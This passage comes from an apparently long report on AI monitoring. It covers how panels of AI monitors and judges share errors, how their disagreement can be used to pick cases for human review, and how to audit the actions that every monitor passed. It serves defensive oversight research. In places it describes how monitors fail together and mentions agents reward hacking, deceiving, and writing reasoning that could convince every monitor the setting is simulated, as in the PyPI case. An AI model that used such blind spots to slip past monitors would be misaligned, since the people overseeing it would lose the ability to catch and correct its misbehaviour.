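The expected figures are already high because they account for each judge's general tendencies, such as marking too harshly. More expensive judges from the same companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

Some of these may not be real errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than they appear. Decider is an adapted version of a Qwen language model, and the code that Perplexity released for training it uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. An activation probe or a check on network traffic would differ more from a language-model judge, so these results don't show that all types of monitor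 fail together.

### Why correlations don't show how often all the monitors fail

Chen proves that pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often three or more monitors will all miss the same case, because panels with identical error rates and pairwise correlations can fail together at different rates.

In the following example, two panels of three monitors each review 100 cases of misbehaviour. In both panels each monitor misses 20 cases and each pair shares 8 misses, so every correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is 2.

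| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by all three monitors | 64 | 56 |
| Missed by exactly one | 12 | 36 |
| Missed by exactly two | 24 | 0 |
| Missed by all three | 0 | 8 |

In panel A, each pair of monitors shares misses on different cases, so every case is caught by at least one monitor. In panel B, all three pairs share the same 8 misses. An operator who investigates whenever any monitor raises an alarm would prefer panel A, which misses nothing. An operator who acts on the majority vote would prefer panel B, which misses 8 cases while panel A misses 24. Neither operator can use the effective number to choose. Chen gives a more extreme example, in which three models are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them.

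Real panels seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%. Its prediction is correct by construction for two models, but it became steadily less accurate as the panel grew. Chen suggests that every model fails on the same few problems, a pattern that pairwise correlations cannot represent.

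Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all the models got wrong. When 18 models had to answer without options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. With options to choose from, some model will usually pick the right one, even if only by guessing. Monitors that choose between "suspicious" and "harmless" probably don't get the same protection against shared failures, because a monitor that detects nothing wrong will normally call a case harmless rather than guess.

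These rates are uncertain because they rest on few failures. The rates for the science questions also depend on how strictly several AI judges marked the answers, ranging from 3.8% under the most lenient rule to 24.1% under the strictest. But the proof doesn't depend on these rates. An operator who wants to know how often the whole panel fails has to count those failures directly.

### Evidence on misbehaviour itself

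Nearly all the studies so far use questions with known answers, and none of the models they judged was trying to hide anything. The closest measurement on misbehaviour is in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026). Jha had 24 open-weight monitors from nine model families score programs, 172 of which contained a planted flaw, and correlated the monitors' scores on the flawed programs. Because the right answer is the same for all of those programs, the correlations show how far the monitors' scores err together, but not how often their yes-or-no verdicts are wrong together.

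Better monitors tended to agree more with the others, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between a monitor's skill and its average agreement. The average correlation was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent monitors from different families. Under the formula, five weak monitors would be equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and five competent monitors to 1.5. The weak panel looks about twice as independent, but largely because its members make unrelated mistakes.

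Choosing monitors for low correlation can therefore make detection worse. Jha measured detection on a scale where a monitor that scores cases at random gets 0.05 and a perfect one gets 1, counting only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms. On new cases, panels of three monitors chosen only for skill scored 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the best single monitor, and panels chosen only for low agreement scored 0.07. When Jha compared partners of similar skill, a partner from another model family improved detection no more than one from the same family, although the study was too small to rule out a small benefit.

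Jha also found that such results depend heavily on which monitors are in the pool. With 22 monitors, same-family pairs agreed significantly more than other pairs. Adding two monitors shrank the difference by over a third, and it was no longer significant. The largest monitors Jha used had 32 billion parameters, so the correlations among frontier monitors could be different.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides a little evidence on frontier models. It tests whether agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, which is known as reward hacking. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. The paper also compares both judges with human labels on 25 runs, mostly chosen because they were difficult. Each judge was wrong on 6 of these, and both were wrong on 5 of the 23 where they agreed.

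In these figures, each judge's error rate is 0.24 and the rate at which both are wrong is 0.20, so their error correlation is (0.20 − 0.0576)/0.1824 = 0.78, and the two judges were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. This correlation is higher than any of the averages on ordinary questions, but it comes from a handful of errors in an unrepresentative sample that mixes reward hacking with honest runs. It is a reason to collect more labels, but is far from a reliable estimate for monitors in general.

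For deception, even a rough calculation may be impossible. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), four AI judges labelled the same 600 responses as deceptive or not. Their agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's main judge scored between 0.39 and 0.63 with each of the other three, and the two strongest of those three scored 0.80 with each other. But nobody has established which responses were deceptive, so there is no way to count the judges' errors.

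## Using disagreement to choose cases for review

Human reviewers can read only a small share of the cases that monitors score, so an operator has to choose which ones to send them. Cases with split verdicts are an obvious first choice, since Kohli found that panels were wrong more often when they split. But a reviewer can do little with some splits, such as those that would disappear if the same monitors scored the case again.

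### Four causes of a split verdict

A split can have several causes at once, and each has its own test and remedy.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor's answer varies between runs | Repeat the same call | Average several runs |
| Monitors differ in strictness | Adjust each monitor's scores for its usual level | Reset the thresholds |
| The rule is ambiguous | Check whether people disagree too | Clarify the rule |
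| Evidence is missing | Add evidence and run the panel again | Give monitors fuller records |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much two OpenAI judges' verdicts varied when they compared the same pairs of answers 50 times, across 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the task. Most tasks were stable, but on eight of them both judges differed from their most common verdict more than 20% of the time. The judges were small, older models comparing answers of similar quality, so the rates may be lower for stronger monitors and clearer cases.

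Most of the disagreement between judges was not due to randomness. Taking each judge's majority verdict over all 50 runs removes most of the randomness, but Yagubyan's two judges still matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%). *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran judges ten times on the same outputs. The standard deviation between its three judges was two to four times that of a single judge across runs. Squaring those ratios suggests that randomness accounted for roughly 6% to 18% of the variance between judges.

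Repeating calls quickly becomes expensive. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, but matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs. On the 15 least stable tasks, even 90% took 15 runs. Turning off random sampling reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

Repeated runs with the same prompt also miss instability caused by the prompt's wording. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends paraphrasing the instructions to measure this effect, but warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate.

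A monitor that always gives the same answer may still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of them. Running monitors repeatedly on the same case can show that a disagreement is random, but not which monitor to believe.

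**Strictness.** In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI judges marked essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human markers, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. On another set of essays, the judges' average marks spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by 1% at most.

The gaps between these judges changed with the quality of the essay, so subtracting each monitor's average score would not fully remove them. An operator can instead convert each score to a percentile of that monitor's scores on a common set of transcripts. Suppose one monitor gives an action 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. If both scores are at the 90th percentile for their monitors, the monitors rank the action equally and the threshold causes the disagreement.

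Monitors sometimes disagree because the rules they apply are ambiguous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. When the researchers read the disputed cases, they found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, so the different rates don't necessarily mean that some models were stricter. In one case, o3 flagged a response about loan underwriting because it had no financial disclaimer, although the context was educational.

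An operator can test for ambiguity by asking several people to judge the same case independently and keeping their individual answers. A single pooled label isn't enough, because *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that comparing AI judges with one can make them look as good as people or better where human raters disagree. The operator can also specify an interpretation and run the panel again. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that guidance on how to read a rule reduced disagreement in a panel of five judges. Operators should also ask about one rule at a time, because *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on a full set of rules can conflict with their verdicts on the individual rules.

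AI judges can also agree on cases that divide experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave 1 to 2 marks and the other two gave 6 to 8. The 26 AI judges didn't split this way, and even the one closest to the strict examiner didn't consistently give such low marks. Agreement among AI judges therefore doesn't show that a rule is clear.

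If monitors disagree because they are guessing about something the transcript doesn't show, adding network logs or earlier parts of the session should bring their scores closer together. Some disagreements will disappear on a second run even if nothing changes, so the operator also needs to rerun the same cases without the added evidence for comparison. Suppose the monitors disagree on 100 cases. If they still disagree on 80 after a plain rerun and on 50 when they also see the logs, the logs account for 30 of the 50 resolved cases, since about 20 would have resolved without them.

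Giving judges more material doesn't always make them agree. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges decided whether criticisms of scientific papers were justified. They could read the whole paper, but the correlations between their verdicts were only 0.32 to 0.58. Another panel agreed much more when it checked whether reviews had caught errors the researchers had planted, but that panel knew what to look for, whereas the first judges had no correct answers to check against.

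### Separating human disagreement from the judge's ignorance

Lail (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that experts should label cases where an LLM judge's estimate of expert opinion may be inaccurate, rather than cases where experts disagree. Another label can correct the judge's estimate but can't resolve a disagreement among experts.

Lail's method asks a judge to predict how a group of experts would divide, and counts that prediction as a certain number of labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts would call an action misbehaviour, and the prediction counts as five labels, three for misbehaviour and two against. If three real experts then all call the action misbehaviour, the totals become six and two, and the estimate rises to 75%. A statistical model learns from existing labels how much weight to give the judge's predictions.

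The total uncertainty about the next expert's label then has two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

The last term measures the judge's uncertainty due to limited evidence. Suppose the estimated probability of misbehaviour is 50% for two actions, but one estimate rests on the equivalent of 5 labels and the other on 105. Total uncertainty is the same for both. One more label for misbehaviour would move the first estimate to 58% and the second only to 50.5%, so another label is more useful for the action with less evidence.

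Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, where the truth is known exactly. Each roll stood for one expert's label, so a balanced die represented a case on which experts disagree. GPT-5.6 read descriptions of the dice and predicted how the rolls would fall, though some descriptions contained no useful information. The method then combined these predictions with up to ten actual rolls.

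| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| The judge's ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked only the quantity it was supposed to measure. The judge's stated confidence was unreliable. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description was detailed enough for nearly perfect predictions.

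The real-world test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. Lail compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs should receive more labels, and measured how much those labels reduced the error in the estimates of human opinion.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
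| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing the most uncertain cases did no better than choosing at random. However, the method's advantage came almost entirely from counting labels, because the model gave the judge's prediction about the same weight on every pair. The version Lail had planned as the main comparison removed 12.7 units, and its lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

An operator couldn't use the counting rule on new transcripts because they have no labels yet. The operator would need to know which transcripts are unfamiliar to the monitor, and ChaosNLI hardly tested that part of the method. But the distinction still matters for deciding what to do when monitors disagree. If reviewers also disagree, the operator should send the question to whoever writes the rules.

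### Disagreement as a signal for human review

GOVLLM, Dussert's framework for legal compliance, sends an output to a person when the judges' scores vary too much. Dussert calls this variance a sign of regulatory uncertainty. He argues that a split may show that the law is unclear, for example on whether an output breaches European limits on automated decisions, and that a majority vote would hide this.

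The experiments show that the judges disagree, but not that their disagreements mark grey zones. Four small models answered yes-or-no questions about 49 labelled cases and matched the labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Judges like these could easily disagree because of the order of the questions.

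On a separate set of 48 prompts, the judges disagreed sharply about some responses to adversarial prompts. Dussert interprets these as grey-zone cases, but didn't check them against expert judgements. Disagreement can also be measured only in a separate testing module, where all the judges score the same output. In production, each judge scores only the criteria assigned to it, so only one judge scores each criterion.

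An earlier experiment suggests that choosing cases by disagreement may not help. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained groups of models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The models in each group started from the same language model but had different final layers and learned from different samples of the data. They then used disagreement within the groups to choose which comparisons people should label. Models trained on these comparisons were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones.

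Gleave and Irving also tested the groups on labels generated by another model, so they could calculate the exact error. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a base model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later supported this explanation, finding that shared pretraining limits the diversity of such models.

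Later studies compared different models instead of variants of one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* found an advantage in using a second model, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But using different models doesn't guarantee a strong signal. In Kohli's mixed panel, disagreement was about as weakly linked to mistakes as in Gleave and Irving's largest groups.

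*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tests this more directly by comparing disagreement with the panel's average probability. For each of five benchmarks, the researchers ranked panel verdicts by how risky they seemed and accepted the safer half. The table gives the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Half with least divided votes | Half with clearest average probability | Half with lowest combined risk score |
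|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

Disagreement in the votes helped on every benchmark, but the average probability helped more. One likely reason is that a vote counts a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are rough.

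The combined score did best. It uses how close the average probability is to 50%, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and, on three benchmarks, how much the answers change when the researchers alter the prompt. Adding disagreement measured from probabilities can therefore improve on the average alone, though the gain was sometimes small.

### Escalation based on confidence

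In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) send a case to a stronger model when a cheaper judge isn't confident, and leave it undecided if the strongest judge isn't confident either. To measure confidence, they prompt the same judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example judgements by people, and average the probabilities it gives each answer. Each prompt simulates a different annotator, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

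With GPT-4 as the judge, this measure gave a correct verdict higher confidence than an incorrect one 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the model's own probability. Replacing the human judgements in the examples with random ones still gave about 71%, so much of the improvement may come simply from varying the prompt.

The threshold comes from labelled cases:

1. Record the judge's verdict and confidence on every labelled case.
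2. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count how often the verdicts above it disagree with people.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for the size of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold in steps, and stop before the limit exceeds the target.

If 10 of the 200 verdicts above a threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the upper limit with 90% confidence is about 7.6%. Meeting a 6% target would therefore require a higher threshold.

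On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with human preferences. In 1,000 random divisions of the data, their method met the target 91% of the time and decided 63% of the cases. Using a confidence threshold of 0.85 for GPT-4, which assumes that its confidence is accurate, met the target only 0.1% of the time.

People also disagreed more about the cases that the judges left undecided. On average, 82% of annotators supported the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90% in the others. If Lail is right, some of this review would go to cases that one more human opinion can't settle.

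A guarantee of overall agreement is also too weak when misbehaviour is rare, because a monitor that passes every case could meet it. An operator can use the same procedure but should set the target for the share of unreviewed cases that are bad.

### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose a panel of monitors checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad.

| Panel's verdict | Actions | Bad actions | Risk | Reviews per bad action found |
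|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous alarm | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| Split | 480 | 30 | 6.25% | 16 |
| Unanimous pass | 9,420 | 20 | 0.21% | 471 |

Before seeing any verdicts, the operator would put the chance that an action is bad at 1%. When the monitors disagree about an action, that chance rises to 6.25%. Reviewing 480 such actions finds 30 bad ones, while reviewing 480 random actions would find about 5.

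Unanimous alarms are riskier still. An operator who could review only 100 actions would find 50 bad ones among the unanimous alarms but only about 6 among the splits. However, if the system automatically blocks every action that triggers a unanimous alarm, reviewing splits would do more to prevent harm, because the bad actions among the unanimous alarms have already been stopped. Reviewing 100 of the blocked actions would let the operator release the 50 harmless ones.

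Checking every alarm and every split takes 580 reviews and finds 80 bad actions. The other 20 are among the unanimous passes, so no rule based on splits can find them, however low its threshold. Finding them requires a separate check of cases that no monitor flagged.

### Setting the threshold and testing the rule

A case is worth reviewing if its risk multiplied by the harm a review would prevent exceeds the cost of the review. If the harm from missing a bad action equals the cost of 100 reviews, the operator should review any case with a risk above 1%. In the example, that includes every split but no unanimous pass. If the harm exceeds the cost of 471 reviews, the unanimous passes are worth reviewing too. This assumes that reviewers always recognise misbehaviour. If they don't, the risk must be higher to justify a review.

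When reviewers' time is the limit, the operator should rank cases by risk and work down the list until the time runs out. The operator has to estimate risks from labelled cases, and small samples give wide ranges. If 6 of 100 labelled cases where monitors disagree are bad, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%. It is safer to choose a review threshold on one set of labelled cases and check it on another.

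The operator also needs to know whether disagreement is better for choosing cases than the average score, which is available from the same panel run. If monitors only vote yes or no, the amount of disagreement adds nothing to the average, because the average already determines the size of the split and also shows which way the panel leans.

Suppose most monitors raised an alarm in 80 of the 480 splits, and 20 of those actions were bad. In the other 400, only a minority raised an alarm, and 10 actions were bad. The risk is 25% in the first group and 2.5% in the second, a tenfold difference that the operator would miss by grouping all the splits together. With 480 reviews, the rules would perform as follows.

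| Rule | Bad actions found on average |
|---|---|
| Highest average vote | 77.5 |
| All splits | 30 |
| Random sample | 4.8 |

When monitors give scores from 0 to 1, their disagreement might add information beyond the average score, because panels with the same average can have different spreads. But disagreement tends to peak when the average is near the middle of the range. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the standard deviation among five judges was 4.23 in the middle of the range and only 1.11 and 0.68 at the two ends. A test of whether disagreement helps should therefore compare transcripts with similar averages and check whether the more divided ones contain misbehaviour more often.

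If they are, the next step is to compare complete rules for choosing cases on the same past transcripts. One rule ranks cases by average score, another by average score and disagreement together, and a third chooses at random. Each selects the same number of cases, and people review them without knowing which rule chose them.

The comparison should also include the cost of running the panel. If four extra monitors cost 1 cent per action in total, they cost $100 for 10,000 actions. At $5 per review, the same money would pay for 20 more reviews, so the panel is worth running only if it finds more misbehaviour than a single monitor with 20 extra reviews.

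Only the bad actions that one rule finds and the other misses can show which rule is better. Suppose that a rule that adds disagreement finds 12 bad actions that the average score alone misses, but misses 5 that the average score alone finds. If the two rules were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time, so the operator should collect more cases before changing the rule.

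## Checking the cases that every monitor passes

In the example of 10,000 actions, the monitors all missed the same 20 of the 100 bad actions. Several methods can estimate the number of these shared misses or find some of them, and each depends on a different assumption.

### How many misses two monitors share

Suppose two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all misbehaviour, and their misses have a correlation of r. Rearranging the formula for error correlation gives the share that both miss:

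shared misses = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra due to correlation. If each monitor misses 10% and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same 1%, so disagreement exposes 90% of either monitor's misses. If the correlation is 0.3, both miss the same 3.7%, and disagreement exposes only 63%.

| Miss rates | Correlation | Shared misses |
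|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.15 | 2.4% |
| 5% and 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 10% and 40% | 0 | 4.0% |

Here, halving the miss rates helps more than halving the correlation. Adding a monitor with unrelated errors can be worse than adding a similar one if it misses much more misbehaviour.

If an operator knows two monitors' miss rates but not the correlation between their misses, they know only that the rate at which both miss can't exceed the lower of the two. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, it could be anything from zero to 5%. The formula also works only for pairs of monitors, since Chen showed that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a larger panel fails together.

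### Activation probes share errors too

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers counted false agreements, in which two models accept the same false claim. These are analogous to shared misses, although none of the claims concerned misbehaviour.

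One measure of each model's judgement was the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was a probe on the model's activations. Probes might share fewer errors than text answers do, because two models could reach the same wrong answer through different internal processes.

The text answers leaned heavily towards "yes", which raised false agreement to 30.2% of false claims. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the answers and the probes accepted the same share of claims. They did this for two kinds of probe, which learn to separate true claims from false ones in different ways.

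| | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Text answers | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

The probes shared fewer errors almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 for mass-mean probes, 0.25 for text answers). When two probes judged the same claims, they disagreed on only about 40% of the better probe's errors. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims, while the text answers involved no training. The two methods did about equally well on simple facts, but on common misconceptions the rate of false agreement was 10.2% for the probes and 21.0% for the text answers.

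Pairing models from different families helped little. With mass-mean probes, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and both were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

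Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which companies built it. Jha's results on planted code flaws similarly favoured choosing monitors for skill rather than for low correlation.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that can prove some shared errors without labels.

1. Take a claim and write its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true.
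2. Ask each judge about the two claims separately.
3. Count the pairs of claims for which both judges accept both claims.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. The judges have jointly accepted at least this share of the false claims.

For example, a judge that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which is true. Suppose two judges consider 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both judges also accept the true claim, so the check counts them. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Their answers are then consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

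No further analysis of the answers can find those four, for the same reason that scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

The check's success depends on the judges. It caught 71% to 98% of false agreements between text answers at their original thresholds, largely because a model that leans towards "yes" often accepts both claims. After the researchers corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes it was 5% to 77%. The 5% figure came from questions about passages, where both mass-mean probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73% of false agreements. These probes were trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore weaken the check even if it still makes mistakes.

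The researchers also tried a standard method that infers error rates from patterns of agreement, assuming that the judges' errors are independent. They used it to estimate the maximum possible rate of false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this estimate for about two thirds of model pairs.

For an AI agent, the two claims could be "the agent did something unauthorised" and "everything the agent did was authorised". Two monitors that accept both claims share an error, but the operator can't tell whether it is a miss or a false alarm. If misbehaviour is rare, nearly all the errors found this way will be on harmless transcripts. The check would also fail to catch some of the most worrying misses. If an agent's reasoning convinces every monitor that its surroundings are simulated, as the model in the PyPI case believed, they could all accept the second claim and reject the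 first.

Changing the transcript may work better than changing the question. Suppose every monitor passes a transcript in which an agent uploads a file to an outside server. The operator could make two copies, one with an instruction that permits uploads and one with an instruction that forbids them. A monitor that passes both copies has missed the violation in the second.

The operator could also delete the agent's reasoning and run the monitors again. The agent's actions stay the same, so a monitor that changes its verdict must be wrong about one version. Anthropic's monitor would have failed this test, because it flagged far more actions once the reasoning was gone. Gorbett and colleagues tried neither this test nor the previous one, and both tests need a rule clear enough to have one right answer. They warn that their guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

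### Alarms based on logic

Disagreement can prove that a panel falls short of a required accuracy. Suppose two judges answer 25 yes-or-no questions and differ on 10. One of them is wrong on each of those 10, so they make at least 10 errors between them, and at least one of them makes 5 or more. That judge is right on at most 20 of the 25, or 80%. An operator who requires 90% from every judge therefore knows that at least one has failed, without knowing any of the correct answers. In general, if two judges differ on a share d of the cases, at least one has an accuracy of 1 − d/2 or less.

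Corrada-Emmanuel turns this reasoning into an alarm that also works with more than two possible answers. The alarm checks every possible split of correct answers among the options and goes off if no split would let all the judges meet the requirement. In one test, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. Their answer totals alone proved that they couldn't both be right more than 46% of the time on all three kinds of case. GPT-4 matched human experts on only 14% of the ties, so the limit can be far above a judge's real accuracy.

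The alarm is never false if every question has one right answer, but it can't identify which judge is at fault. Agreement never sets it off, because the answers the judges share could all be correct, which would give every judge a perfect score. In the example, two monitors that pass all 10,000 actions would not set it off, whatever the requirement, even though 100 of the actions are bad.

Even when monitors disagree, the alarm is a poor test for misses. If two monitors differ on 480 of the 10,000 actions, at least one has an accuracy of 97.6% or less. A monitor that passed everything would be 99% accurate, despite missing all the misbehaviour. The operator could instead require each monitor to catch a certain share of the misbehaviour. Under this requirement alone, the alarm can't go off if both monitors flagged at least one action in common, because that action might be the only bad one,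 in which case both caught all the misbehaviour.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a proposed set of correct answers as one more judge. An operator could treat human reviewers' labels the same way. If both monitors pass an action and a reviewer calls it misbehaviour, either the monitors or the reviewer must be wrong, though logic alone can't show which. The operator still has to decide which passed actions people should review.

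### Ranking the cases that everyone passes

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false agreements among claims that two probes had both accepted. It learned from both models' activations on labelled examples. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it ranked a randomly chosen false agreement above a randomly chosen correct one 82% of the time. On datasets it hadn't seen, the figure fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 67 of 428 tests on new data, it did worse than guessing, so an operator relying on it would have sent reviewers to the wrong cases first.

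A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Logistic probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 90% when ranking the same claims. Using a stronger judge was the best way to find a weak judge's shared errors.

A simpler score measures how close the less confident of the two probes is to its threshold, and it needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranked false agreements correctly 77% of the time with logistic probes and 71% with mass-mean probes. Reviewing the tenth of claims closest to the threshold would find false agreements in 23% of them, compared with 10% for random review.

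Reviewers can start with the passed cases that came closest to raising an alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, they would read a case whose highest suspicion score was 0.45 before one whose highest score was 0.05. Misbehaviour that every monitor scored 0.01 would come last, so reviewers would probably never reach it.

### Random audits

When unanimous passes are sampled at random, a confident miss is as likely to be picked as any other pass. If a share q of these passes is bad, the chance that a random sample of n includes no bad ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30. If reviewers audit 300 passes and find no misbehaviour, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the passes are bad. If they find one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

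The example of 10,000 actions shows how weak a limit of 1% is. The panel passed 9,420 actions unanimously, and 1% of those is 94. Another 80 bad actions set off alarms or split the panel. A clean audit of 300 unanimous passes would therefore be consistent with the panel missing 94 of 174 bad actions, or 54%. The panel actually missed 20 of 100, and an audit of 300 would find none of those 20 about half the time.

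Rarer misbehaviour requires many more audits. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a panel that catches nothing still has a bad-pass rate of only 0.01%. The operator would need about 30,000 clean audits to show that its own panel's rate is lower.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred actions from ten sessions provide less evidence than 300 from separate sessions, because one session's actions are likely to be all harmless or to share the same problem. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misbehaviour. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If reviewers recognise only 80% of bad actions, 300 clean audits give a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. If reviewers believe the same misleading reasoning that the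 monitors read, the audit could be clean however many misses there are.

A sample also cannot include transcripts that the operator has not collected. While assembling material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed transcripts that its first search had missed. No random sample of the original collection, however large, could have included the incident they contained.

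### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

An operator usually has few human labels but a verdict from the monitors on every case. The two can be combined if the operator knows something about the monitors' error rates. Treat the whole panel as a single judge that flags a case whenever any monitor does. If it catches a share t of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless cases, then

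share flagged = t × misbehaviour rate + f × (1 − misbehaviour rate)

which rearranges to

misbehaviour rate = (share flagged − f)/(t − f)

Suppose the panel flags 5% of cases, catches 80% of the misbehaviour and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. The misbehaviour rate is then (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. The panel misses a fifth of the misbehaviour, which is about 0.8% of all cases.

Estimates of t and f are unreliable when there are only a few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates t, f and the rate of bad outputs together, using a small set with human labels and a much larger set with only a judge's verdicts. It also restricts t and f to ranges calculated from the human labels, which prevents implausible estimates.

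On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the average squared error of the estimated rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and estimating the rate separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels.

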